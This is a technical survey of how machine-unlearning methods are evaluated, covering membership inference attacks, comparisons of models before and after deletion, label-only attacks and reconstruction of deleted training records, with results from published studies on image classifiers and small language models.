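A successful membership attack can also mislead. Suppose a developer deletes news articles from 2019 and compares them with articles from 2024, which were not in the model's training data. A classifier could separate the two groups by the names and events they mention, without querying the model. This is a *blind attack*. If it reaches an AUC of 0.9, a membership attack with the same AUC may have found no trace of the deleted articles in the model, and a model retrained without them would appear to leak just as much. Das, Zhang and Tramèr reported in 2024 that blind classifiers did better than membership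 attacks on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

A mismatch between the deleted articles and the comparison articles can also hide a leak. Suppose the unlearned model has an average loss of 2.5 on the deleted articles, where a retrained model would have 3.0. The lower loss shows that the unlearned model still retains some information about them. But if the comparison articles are easier to predict and also average 2.5, an attack based on the loss will find no difference between the two sets.

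Naderloui and colleagues checked their image data for this problem by measuring how much the class labels of the deleted and comparison images overlapped. They also trained a linear classifier, with no access to the unlearned model, to tell the two groups apart using features extracted by a vision transformer. Its accuracy was 52.0% on CIFAR-10, 51.3% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 53.3% on TinyImageNet. With 250 images in each group, chance alone can easily move accuracy by two or three points, so there is no sign of a shift that could explain RULI's results. They left out the deletion of whole classes because a blind attack would succeed there. If every deleted picture shows a dog and the comparison pictures show other things, the attack only has to recognise dogs.

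In the text experiments, the deleted and comparison sequences were drawn at random from the same source. Random assignment is a better safeguard than checking the two groups for differences, since a check can miss differences that nobody thought to test for. But real deletion requests are not random. People who ask for deletion may differ from those who don't, and a developer has no natural comparison group.

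### Averages and individuals

To find the vulnerable images for the RULI experiments, Naderloui and colleagues trained 256 shadow models and ran LiRA on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They called an image vulnerable if the attack could identify it as training data at a false positive rate of 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, 627 images (2.5%) qualified, compared with 10.3% on CIFAR-100. A random forget set of 600 CIFAR-10 images would therefore contain about 15 vulnerable ones, too few to affect an average much.

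The table gives RULI's accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. GA+ is gradient ascent followed by further training on the retain set. The "protected" images in the mixed forget sets are those LiRA could not identify. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Method | Random forget set | Mixed set: protected images | Mixed set: vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|---|
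| $\ell_1$-sparse | 48% / 1% | 48% / 1% | 53% / 2% |
| SCRUB | 52% / 3% | 50% / 0% | 68% / 9% |
| GA+ | 55% / 7% | 54% / 0% | 69% / 23% |
| NegGrad+ | 53% / 4% | 52% / 2% | 72% / 18% |

The last two columns describe the same unlearned models. After SCRUB, people with protected images would be safe from this attack, but those with vulnerable images would be much easier to identify.

Real forget sets may contain a smaller share of vulnerable examples than one half, so Naderloui and colleagues reduced the share to about 5% and retuned SCRUB. RULI's accuracy on the vulnerable images was still 68.5%.

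SCRUB did much better when *all* the forgotten images were vulnerable: RULI's accuracy was only 54.5%. This is probably because unlearning averages its updates over small batches, so images that need little change dilute the update for images that need a lot. Sorting the batches by how strongly the model had memorized each image reduced RULI's accuracy against SCRUB to 61%, which supports this explanation. To sort them this way, a developer would need to know the memorization scores in advance, and estimating them usually means training many models.

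Drawing conclusions about one person from the success of an attack that needs little compute is just as risky. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) benchmarked 18 unlearning methods and ran a population attack on models trained from ten random seeds. On CIFAR-100, the attack flagged 10% of the forget set as deleted training data on all ten seeds, even when the models had been retrained without those images. If each result were an independent coin toss, only about one image in a thousand would be flagged all ten times. The attack must have been responding to the images themselves, probably because their losses are distinctive in any model.

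Cadet and colleagues also found images that the attack flagged on every seed for 13 of the 18 methods, and they describe these images as difficult to forget. Some may be, but the result for retrained models means that the attack might flag others even in a model that was never trained on them.

### Two targets for an unlearned model

Georgiev and colleagues pointed out that a badly damaged model can pass a membership test. *Deep Unlearn* includes a mild case. A method called Masked Small Gradients, which resets some of the weights and then trains on the retain set, held the population attack to 50% on CIFAR-100. But the resulting ResNet-18 classified only 38% of test images correctly, compared with 55% for a retrained network.

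RULI therefore consists of two attacks with different targets. For each example $x$, the shadow models supply three sets of scores:

- *Unlearned* scores come from models that trained on $x$ and then unlearned it.
- *Held-out* scores come from models that never trained on $x$ but did unlearn other examples.
- *Out* scores come from models that never trained on $x$ and went through no unlearning.

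If $s$ is the score under test, the two attacks use the ratios

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{unlearned})}{p(s \mid \text{held-out})} \qquad\qquad \Psi(x) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{unlearned})}{p(s \mid \text{out})}$$

RULI estimates these densities from the observed distribution of scores, without assuming it is Gaussian as U-LiRA does. The first ratio measures *privacy leakage*, and someone with access to the released model could use it. The second measures *efficacy*, or how closely unlearning imitates retraining. The second ratio is an audit rather than a practical attack, because the evaluator has to supply scores from the unlearned model for deleted examples and from a retrained model for the rest.

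The two targets differ because unlearning changes a model's behaviour even on examples it neither trained on nor unlearned. Naderloui and colleagues plotted "held-out" and "out" scores for 12 random CIFAR-10 images, and the distributions differed for every image under all three heuristic methods shown.

A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other, as $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning did in the earlier results. Against SCRUB, the efficacy attack was right 67.4% of the time, about as often as the privacy attack. On TinyImageNet, the efficacy attack was right at least 66% of the time against $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning and at least 71% against SCRUB, while the privacy attack never exceeded 64% against either. The privacy measure matters to a person worried about exposure, while a regulator who wants the model to behave as though the data had never been used needs the efficacy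 measure.

### Membership scores for large language models

Per-example attacks take a lot of computation. For 1,200 target images, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much as training a single shadow model, and RULI 36 times as much. The only language models they tested RULI on were two very small ones, GPT2-small and Pythia-70m, which they fine-tuned to memorize seven-token sequences and then made to unlearn them. The privacy attack reached a true positive rate of up to 54% at a false positive rate of 1%, and the efficacy attack reached an accuracy of up to 90%. Naderloui and colleagues doubt that per-example attacks are practical for production-scale models.

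Researchers who work with larger models often use scores that require only the model under test. A popular one is Min-K%, which looks at the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model found most surprising:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x_i \in E} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $E$ is the $k$% of tokens in the text $x$ to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probabilities, but a text full of stock phrases also contains few, whether or not the model trained on it. Min-K% applies one rule to every text, so it has the same weakness as the population attacks on images, and it is sensitive to any difference between the deleted and comparison texts.

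Papers disagree on which scores are good. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, used Min-K% on Phi-1.5B, a small language model that had unlearned two of TOFU's invented authors. They count a *higher* AUC as better, reasoning that the forgotten texts then look less like training data. The original model had an AUC of 0.439. Among ten unlearning methods, gradient ascent had the lowest AUC, 0.502, and their own method, UUE, had the highest, 0.637.

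Whether this order is right depends on the comparison texts, about which Wang and colleagues say only that they followed an earlier protocol. If the model had never seen these texts, a retrained model should have an AUC of about 0.5, which would make gradient ascent the best of the ten methods and UUE the worst. If the texts were retained training data, a retrained model should score above 0.5, and a higher AUC would be better only up to that model's score. The AUC of a retrained model would show which case applies, but Wang and colleagues include a retrained model in their main TOFU results and not in their membership results.

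The AUCs are also noisy, because two authors supply only 40 questions and answers, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05 or more. The gap between UUE and its variant UUE-L, which scored 0.615, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. More worryingly, the original model could reproduce the forget-set answers almost word for word, yet its AUC was close to 0.5. If the comparison texts were unseen, Min-K% performed close to chance on data the model had memorized. Wang and colleagues treat the test as supplementary evidence and warn that such scores are sensitive to the choice of texts.

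Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, use the same score but treat an AUC near 0.5 as good unlearning. They made OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, unlearn questions about claims from scientific papers. For one set of questions about retracted papers, the AUC was 0.51 on the deleted questions and 0.82 on differently worded questions about the same claims. Under their rule, 0.82 is the worst result in the table, but it would be the best if higher scores meant better unlearning.

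### The first NeurIPS competition

A 2023 competition avoided most of these problems, at considerable expense. It ran on the data-science platform Kaggle as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers trained a model to guess people's ages from photos of their faces, and the teams had to make it forget some of those people in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

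*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected scores for each forgotten photograph from 512 unlearned models and 512 retrained ones, then searched for the rule that best distinguished the two groups of models. Both groups are scored on the same photograph, so differences between deleted and comparison photographs cannot distort the result.

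The search covered two kinds of rule. One splits the scores at a single threshold. The other asks whether a score falls between two thresholds, which helps when the unlearned scores bunch up in the middle of a wide spread of retrained ones. From the best rule's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), the organisers estimated the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of certified unlearning:

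$$\hat\varepsilon = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

Ignoring $\delta$, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time in each direction gives $\hat\varepsilon \approx 0.4$, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives $\hat\varepsilon \approx 2.2$. This value is estimated from particular attacks, so it is not a guarantee. The points for a photograph halved with each further step of 0.5 in $\hat\varepsilon$, so a photograph with the 10% error rate would get a sixteenth of the points of one with the 40% rate. The organisers averaged the points over the forget set and reduced the result if the model had become less accurate than a retrained one.

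Several of the leading entries beat established methods, including SCRUB and NegGrad+. Most first damaged the model, for example by resetting layers or adding noise, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights and received the largest penalty for lost accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours the entrants, who had developed their methods to do well on this score.

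The most common shortcut is to compare the unlearned and retrained models' average accuracy on the forget set. In tests, methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores, so the accuracy gap was a poor substitute for the forgetting score.

The compute this evaluation needs is hard to justify in routine use. The most thorough version required training 1,024 fresh models of each kind and repeating this 20 times. A developer with that much compute could retrain the model instead. The evaluation is worth running only if a method tested once can be trusted on new data, and the evidence for that was mixed. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, some of the leading entries still beat the established methods after light tuning, but others did not.

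### Testing groups of examples

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that needs no retrained model or shadow models. They reason that examples used together to train a network all shaped its weights, so its activations for them should be statistically dependent.

The test takes a group of forgotten images, splits it at random into two halves of $n$ images and records the network's activations for each. It then computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a general measure of dependence:

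$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\text{Tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrices $K$ and $L$ hold the similarities between activations within the first and second halves, respectively, and $H$ centres them. The test shuffles the second half 200 times to obtain a distribution of values. It does the same for images known to be in the training data and for images known to be outside it, then checks which of these two distributions the forgotten group resembles more.

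Zhang and colleagues first tried this on retrained ResNet-18s, where they knew the right answer. When they deleted 10% of CIFAR-10 and tested images in groups of 1,000, the test's F1 score was 0.95 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The score was only 0.66 with AllCNN, a simpler network.

On unlearned models, the new test gave very different results from a standard membership attack. The attack had a success rate of 0.30 on both a retrained model and a model unlearned with a method called Unroll, so by that measure Unroll matched retraining. The new test classed 87% of forgotten groups as outside the training data for the retrained model, but only 3% for the Unroll model. Accuracy also suggested a problem with Unroll, since its model classified 99.2% of the forgotten images correctly, against 93.3% for the retrained model. However, a method that trains on random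 labels was nearly as accurate, at 98.6%, and the new test classed 84% of its groups as outside the training data. It isn't clear which measure is right in that case.

There is also reason to doubt that the test measures dependence. Shuffling the second half makes the pairing between the halves arbitrary. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the criterion reduces to

$$\frac{\text{Tr}(HKH)\,\text{Tr}(HLH)}{(n-1)^3}$$

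The test depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half. It may work because training pushes the activations for training images further apart. That would be a useful signal, but a different one. An unlearning method could then pass by changing that spread without removing much else.

A test that needs hundreds of images at a time cannot show whether one person's deletion request worked. Zhang and colleagues add that it may count general deterioration of the model as deliberate unlearning, and that its results depend on the choice of reference images.

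### Cheap attacks as a way to rank methods

Hayes and colleagues observed that a low-compute attack may still show which of two methods leaks less, even when it understates the leakage. *Deep Unlearn* offers some support for this. Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, which transposes weights in the network's convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set, shared first place against the low-compute population attack, ranking in the top group for all nine combinations of dataset and network. Both also resisted U-LiRA on CIFAR-10. But Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA only on the best performers, so their results cannot show whether the population attack had wrongly ruled out a good method.

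In the competition, the ranking of the leading methods was stable across all versions of the evaluation except the one that needed the least compute, which derived every unlearned model from a single original model. The organisers had used that version to judge the contest, and it underrated one of the leading entries.

The RULI results on CIFAR-10 show a similar pattern when the forget set changes from random to vulnerable images. $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning remains the hardest to attack and SCRUB the second hardest, while GA+ and NegGrad+ swap places. Leakage changes far more than the order does. Against SCRUB, RULI's lead over guessing grows from about 2 points to 18.

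## Attackers who can compare the model before and after deletion

An attacker who has both the original model and the unlearned model can compare their answers to the same input. Suppose the original model gives the correct label of a photograph a probability of 96%, and the unlearned model gives it 84%. Neither score alone shows that the photograph was in the training data, because many photographs outside it would get similar scores. But if the scores of all the other photographs the attacker tries change by only one or two points, a fall of 12 points suggests that the developer deleted this one.

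The comparison works because both scores are for the same photograph. How easy the photograph is to classify affects both scores similarly, so much of that effect cancels out.

Several kinds of people could compare both versions. Customers may have saved an online service's earlier answers, and anyone who downloaded an open-weight model keeps the old copy. A person who asked for a deletion may query the model before and after to check that the developer complied. The operator usually keeps old versions too. It already knows who asked for deletions, but an employee or intruder with access to the archived models may not.

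These membership inference attacks all need a candidate record to test, since they can only confirm that a record the attacker already has was in the training data. (Rebuilding a deleted record from the two models is a different attack.) Confirmation can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

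### The first attack on both versions

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure this risk. Its attacker queries the models from before and after deletion with the same record and gets a list of class probabilities from each. The attacker either joins the two lists or subtracts one from the other, then gives the result to a classifier that predicts whether the developer deleted the record or never used it. To train this classifier, the attacker builds shadow models on other data, retrains them without one record, and notes how the outputs change.

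The main experiments used retraining from scratch, so the deleted record had no influence on the unlearned model. Three of the five main datasets were tables: Adult (census data on income), traffic accidents, and Instagram check-ins in New York. The other two were image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Each original model was trained on 5,000 records, and each unlearned model on all but one of them. The table compares this attack with an ordinary membership attack on the original model.

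| Data | Model | Training / test accuracy | AUC, original model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | 85% / 83% | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult | Small neural network | 77% / 76% | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Accidents | Decision tree | 72% / 70% | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Check-ins | Logistic regression | 51% / 44% | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | Small neural network | 95% / 95% | 0.496 | 0.511 |
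| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet (large neural network) | 94% / 48% | 0.630 | 0.881 |

Surprisingly, even models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data can be highly vulnerable to a before-and-after comparison. An ordinary membership inference attack relies on a gap in performance between the two kinds of data, so it fails on the decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. The comparison works without that gap because removing one record can change how a decision tree branches, sharply changing its output for that record.

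Chen and colleagues concluded that their attack was relatively independent of overfitting. Their figures support this for decision trees but not for neural networks. The only network in the table that leaked badly was severely overfitted. On networks that generalised well, the attack performed close to chance, possibly because retraining a network changes its outputs at random, which can hide the effect of one record in 5,000.

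Deleting records together partly protects each of them. When the developer removed ten check-in records at once, the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. Splitting the training data into shards also weakened the attack, probably because it reduces each record's influence.

The attack worked almost as well when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target model's. Shadow decision trees built on New York check-ins reached an AUC of 0.931 against a model of Los Angeles check-ins, compared with 0.944 when both used data from the same source.

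Chen and colleagues tried four defences. One version of the attack had an AUC of 0.976 against an undefended logistic regression model on the check-in data. Publishing just the highest probability lowered this only to 0.947. Temperature scaling, which rescales the model's outputs to reduce overconfidence, lowered it to 0.635, and publishing only the predicted label lowered it to 0.546. Training the models from before and after deletion with differential privacy lowered it to 0.519, but such training makes models less accurate.

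### Attacks that need only labels

Publishing only labels seems the most attractive of these defences because it leaves the model unchanged, but Chen and colleagues warned that an attacker might be able to work out the missing probabilities from the labels. In 2022, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Unlearning without Dependence of Posteriors* presented the first black-box attack on unlearning that uses only predicted labels.

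Label-only attacks of this kind borrow from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a model's answer. The attacker alters an image until the model changes its label. The size of the alteration shows how far the image lies from the border between two classes, and the attacker can use this distance in place of the missing probability.

In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the attacks on ResNet-18 models unlearned by retraining. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' attack fell to an AUC of 0.519 when the attacker saw only predicted labels, while the stronger of two label-only attacks reached 0.952. That stronger attack reached 0.793 on chest X-rays and 0.725 on celebrity photographs.

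On CIFAR-10, the label-only attack scored 0.952, far better than the 0.660 that Chen and colleagues' attack scored with full probabilities. Hiding the probabilities had seemed to work because the attack used to test it was weak. Part of the 0.952 may come from the original model alone, since an image's distance from the border could suggest that the model trained on it. Qian and colleagues' basic attack on the original model alone did no better than chance, but a stronger one might do better.

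### Deletions that match retraining exactly

A critic could still suspect that these leaks come from imperfect or noisy unlearning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues removed that possibility by attacking models whose deletions match retraining up to rounding error. Their classifier is linear in a fixed set of image features, so they could write down exactly what a deletion changes. For a single deleted record $z$,

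$$W' - W = A'^{-1}\,\phi(z)\,e(z)^{\top}$$

Here $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after the deletion, $\phi(z)$ holds the record's features, and $e(z)$ is the original model's error on the record for each class. The matrix $A'$ summarises the features of the remaining data. If an attacker tries a candidate $x$, its class scores change by

$$\phi(x)^{\top} A'^{-1}\,\phi(z)\; e(z)^{\top}$$

The part before $e(z)$ is a number that measures how similar the candidate is to the deleted record, adjusted for the remaining data. It is positive when the candidate is the deleted record, so the new model fits that record worse than the old one did. Deleting a record that the old model fitted almost perfectly, and that resembles many others, barely changes the model. When several records are deleted at once, their effects add up and partly mask one another.

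Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted 256 small classifiers of this kind and deleted a random tenth of the training data from each. U-LiRA did no better than chance against the new model alone, as it did against a retrained model. It reached an AUC of 0.953 for a batch of 250 deletions and 0.9998 for a single deletion when it used both the old and new models. On other datasets and image features, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98.

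At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found between 11% and 36% of the records deleted in batches of 250. If an attacker had 10,000 candidate records, 250 of which had been deleted, the attack would correctly identify between about 28 and 90 deleted records and wrongly flag about ten others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately overfitted the classifiers to make them leak information about their training data, so the old model alone would probably reveal some of it. The figures are therefore not typical of a well-trained classifier. They still show that better unlearning would not solve the problem, because no unlearning method can do better than matching retraining exactly. An exact match may even help the attacker, because the two models then differ only by the effect of the deleted records.

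A model can therefore behave as if the developer had never used the data and still help reveal who asked for deletion. Publishing only labels brought the attack close to chance on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that hiding the requests would require a separate privacy mechanism, such as calibrated noise, which they did not test.

### People who did not ask for deletion

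Deletion can also expose people whose data stay in the training set, as Hayes and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. U-LiRA did better than before on nearly 70% of the retained images after NegGrad+, and on more than half after SCRUB and $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning.

If unlearning only shifted the scores at random, about half of the images would become easier to detect. "More than half" is therefore weak evidence of harm, while 70% is harder to explain by chance. Neither figure measures how much more exposed the images became.

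Hayes and colleagues think the cause is that many unlearning methods train the model again on the retain set, which increases overfitting to those examples. They suggest using differential privacy during this stage.

The attacker in that experiment still sees only one model at a time. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who asks for a deletion in order to compare the two versions and find out whose data remain. The attack uses the change in the probability of an image's correct label:

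$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

A large change in confidence indicates a deleted image, while a small change indicates a retained one, because the network remains confident about an image it has memorized in both versions, whereas its confidence on unseen images shifts. To identify retained images, the attacker rescales the change to $\log\frac{1+\Delta}{1-\Delta}$, which has no upper or lower limit, and fits one Gaussian for retained images and one for unseen images. The attacker uses the same two Gaussians for every image, so this is a population attack, and a few dozen shadow models are enough.

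Xue and colleagues retrained networks without 5% of their training data and tested the attack on 1,000 images, half retained and half unseen. The table shows the attack's accuracy on ResNet-18 and the results of the same procedure using one model's confidence. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Information used | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's confidence | 84.2% | 70.0% |
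| Unlearned model's confidence | 85.8% | 70.2% |
| Change between the two | 93.9% | 82.1% |

The CIFAR-10 result probably overstates how well the attack works. When Xue and colleagues retrained the ResNet-18, its accuracy on validation images fell from 81% to 67%. Losing 5% of the training data would not normally lower accuracy that much, and the attack relies on big shifts on unseen images. The SVHN result is better evidence of a real effect, because retraining lowered accuracy by only about half a point and the comparison still improved the attack by 12 points.

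Deletion itself may not be the cause, though. A model's confidence on unseen images would probably differ between any two training runs on much the same data, so a routine update might expose people in the same way.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, released in May 2026, combines the two questions. Its attack, TC-UMIA, classifies each record as deleted, retained or never used in training. The attacker takes the probability each model gives the correct label and feeds both numbers, or their sum and difference, to a small neural network trained on shadow models. The sum helps separate records the model trained on from those it didn't, and the difference helps identify the deleted ones.

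The attack sorted equal numbers from each of three groups, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the attack's micro F1-score, which here equals its overall accuracy, against ResNet-18 models. CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 80.0% | 59.3% | 92.5% |
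| Retraining one shard | 82.3% | 59.0% | 95.6% |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 80.0% | 62.9% | 92.8% |
| SCRUB | 73.6% | 57.0% | 89.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 74.9% | 56.9% | 82.9% |

Heuristic methods often leaked less information to the attacker than retraining did. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* attributes this to incomplete forgetting, which leaves some deleted images looking like retained ones. A low attack score can therefore indicate poor unlearning.

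Attacks also identified more of the retained images when they used both models than when they used only one. On TinyImageNet, with retraining as the unlearning method, an ordinary membership attack identified 72% of the retained images as training data using the original model and 86% using the retrained model. TC-UMIA, which uses both models, identified 95%.

The ordinary attack flagged more retained images after unlearning for all five methods in the table, which complicates the explanation from Hayes and colleagues. Retraining starts from scratch and gradient ascent, as the paper describes it, uses only the forget set, so neither gives a finished model extra training on the retain set. The paper argues that training fits the remaining data more closely once the forget set is gone. However, these percentages don't include false alarms, so the same rise would appear if the attack had become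 more likely to label any image as training data.

The paper also found that the difference in probabilities alone was poor at separating retained images from unseen ones, although Xue and colleagues rely on it entirely. The large drop in accuracy in their CIFAR-10 networks may partly explain the disagreement.

Overfitting made TC-UMIA much more accurate. It was right 53.4% of the time when both CIFAR-10 models had a large gap between training and test accuracy, but only 37.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, when both gaps were small. Together with Chen and colleagues' results on MNIST, this suggests that good generalisation protects neural networks from comparison attacks, at least on average. Neither study looked separately at the unusual images that a network is most likely to memorise.

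There is less evidence on language models. TC-UMIA was right 73.7% of the time on Pythia-70m, a very small model that researchers had fine-tuned to classify sentences and then retrained, and 70.6% of the time when they used NPO to unlearn instead. But the fine-tuned model was severely overfitted, classifying 99% of its training sentences correctly and only 46% of new ones. Qian and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' attack also worked on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

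Defences for retained data make models less accurate. Differential privacy reduced Xue and colleagues' attack to near chance, but it lowered the networks' accuracy by 33 to 43 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was a better compromise against TC-UMIA. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's score from 62.9% to 43.9% and the model's accuracy by about five points.

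### How many attackers hold both versions

*Apollo* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2025) objects that attacks that need both models have limited feasibility in practice. This objection is reasonable for models that people can only query online. The attacker must rely on answers saved before the deletion, and most customers have no reason to ask about a stranger's record. A label-only attack is even harder, because the attacker must have tested many altered copies of the record on the old model.

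*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* defends its assumption by noting that commercial platforms such as DataRobot and H2O.ai support model versioning. That shows operators can keep old versions, but not that outsiders can query them.

In most of these studies, the deletion is the only difference between the two versions of the model, but a company may process many deletion requests and add new data before an attacker looks again. Chen and colleagues found that their attack weakened as the number of deletions between the attacker's two snapshots grew, though its AUC against logistic regression was still at least 0.84 with fewer than ten deletions.

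Someone who plans ahead can get around much of this. In Xue and colleagues' scenario, the user chooses when to request the deletion and can query the model about other people's records just before. An insurer that routinely ran applicants' records through a hosted model and kept the answers would already have the pre-deletion outputs, even if it had never planned an attack.

The objection fails for open-weight models. The developer cannot recall downloaded copies, so once it releases an unlearned version, anyone who kept the original can compare the two with unlimited queries.

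## Recovering the content of deleted data

An attacker who has the model from before and after a deletion can sometimes work out the contents of a deleted record they have never seen. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, call this *deletion reconstruction*. They distinguish it from *deletion inference*, in which the attacker receives two records and must tell which one the developer deleted. In reconstruction, the attacker receives no records and must produce all or part of the deleted one. This is harder, and an attacker who can do it can also do inference.

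Gao and colleagues' simplest example is a model that reveals the sum of its training records. If the records are a thousand salaries, a total of £41,250,000 reveals almost nothing about any one person, but if the total falls to £41,212,000 after one deletion, the deleted salary was £38,000. They also recovered deleted sentences in full from bigram and trigram models, early language models that predict each word from the one or two words before it.

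### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as an income, by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error. Let $x$ be the deleted record's features and $y$ its true value, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be those of the retained records. Training uses the retained records only through two sums:

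$$A = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top \qquad\qquad b = \sum_i x_i\, y_i$$

$A$ is the second-moment matrix, which captures how large the features are and how they vary together. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives one equation for the original weights $w$ and another for the retrained weights $w'$:

$$(A + x x^\top)\,w = b + x\,y \qquad\qquad A\,w' = b$$

Subtracting the first from the second and rearranging gives

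$$A\,(w' - w) = x\,(x^\top w - y)$$

The bracket on the right is the original model's prediction error on the deleted record, a single number $e$. Deletion therefore changes the weights by $A^{-1}x\,e$. This is the formula Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for their classifiers, but with one output instead of several. An attacker who knows $A$ can multiply the weight change by $A$ to get $e\,x$, the deleted record times an unknown number.

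Suppose $A = \text{diag}(100, 50)$, the deleted record is $x = (3, 4)$ and the error is 0.5. The weights change by $(0.015, 0.04)$. Multiplying this change by $A$ gives $(1.5, 2.0)$, which is proportional to $x$ but half as large.

The attacker can recover the scale if the model has a constant feature. Most regression models include one, equal to 1 in every record, to provide an intercept. Suppose the retain set has 20 records and the other two features average zero, so that $A = \text{diag}(100, 50, 20)$. The weights now change by $(0.015, 0.04, 0.025)$, and multiplying by $A$ gives $(1.5, 2.0, 0.5)$. The attacker knows that the last entry should be 1, so they divide by 0.5 to get $(3, 4, 1)$. The 0.5 is also the prediction error, so subtracting it from the original model's prediction gives the record's true value.

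The attacker doesn't have the retained records, but can estimate $A$ from a public sample of the same population. If the estimate is 10% too high for the first feature, the attack returns 3.3 instead of 3. A smaller sample makes every entry of the estimate too small by the same factor, but that factor cancels in the division. The size of the model's prediction error on the deleted record cancels too, so a record that the model predicted fairly well is just as exposed as one that it predicted badly, unless the error is exactly zero, in which case there is nothing to recover.

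Deleting several records together offers some protection, because the attacker then recovers only a weighted sum of them.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, tested this attack on models that they retrained in full after deleting one record. On US census data from New York, California and Texas, they reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly from crude regressions that explained only about 30% of the variation in income. LiRA, the per-example membership attack, did little better than guessing against linear models of the same data.

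The attack extends to other simple models. If the regression runs on fixed features that another function computes from the input, the attacker recovers the features and then searches for an input that produces them. If the model minimises a loss other than squared error, the attacker replaces $A$ with the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the original weights. Multiplying the weight change by the Hessian gives roughly the gradient of the loss on the deleted record, which is the direction in which that record pulled the weights. In a logistic regression, this gradient is a multiple of the record.

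These extensions rely on approximations, and the reconstructions were less exact. On models that predicted whether someone's income was high or low, the attack still closely reconstructed many records. Against a support vector machine classifier on random features, it did only about as well as simply picking the public record whose prediction changed the most. On images, it produced recognisable versions of deleted digits, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs, though the CIFAR-10 models classified only 40% to 50% of test images correctly.

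### Deep image classifiers

No such formula exists for a deep network. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the difference between the old and new weights as an estimate of the deleted image's gradient. The attack starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce on the original model, and adjusts the pixels until that gradient points in the same direction as the weight difference. A penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels keeps the result looking like a photograph.

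Researchers trained networks on 80% of the data, fine-tuned them on the rest and then removed one image from the fine-tuning set. The recovered images were recognisable after a heuristic method that undoes the image's effect in a single gradient step, but mostly unrecognisable after retraining.

The first result is unsurprising, because a single gradient step makes the weight difference almost identical to the gradient the attacker needs. The result is weaker evidence about methods that take many steps and also train on the retain set. Retraining introduces new randomness, which obscures the deleted image's contribution. Hu and colleagues could recover some recognisable objects after retraining when the fine-tuning set had only eight images, but few real applications would use such a small set.

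More deletions and longer fine-tuning also made recovery harder. When the developer deleted 128 images at once with the heuristic method, Hu and colleagues still showed five readable reconstructions, but they had selected these from the rest.

Another attacker could only query the original and unlearned models. For each class, this attacker builds artificial images that the original model assigns to that class with near certainty, then picks the class whose confidence falls most in the unlearned model. When retraining removed all of one class's roughly 50 images, the attacker named the right class in nine of ten cases. When retraining removed a tenth of them, the attacker was right in three of ten cases, compared with one in ten for guessing.

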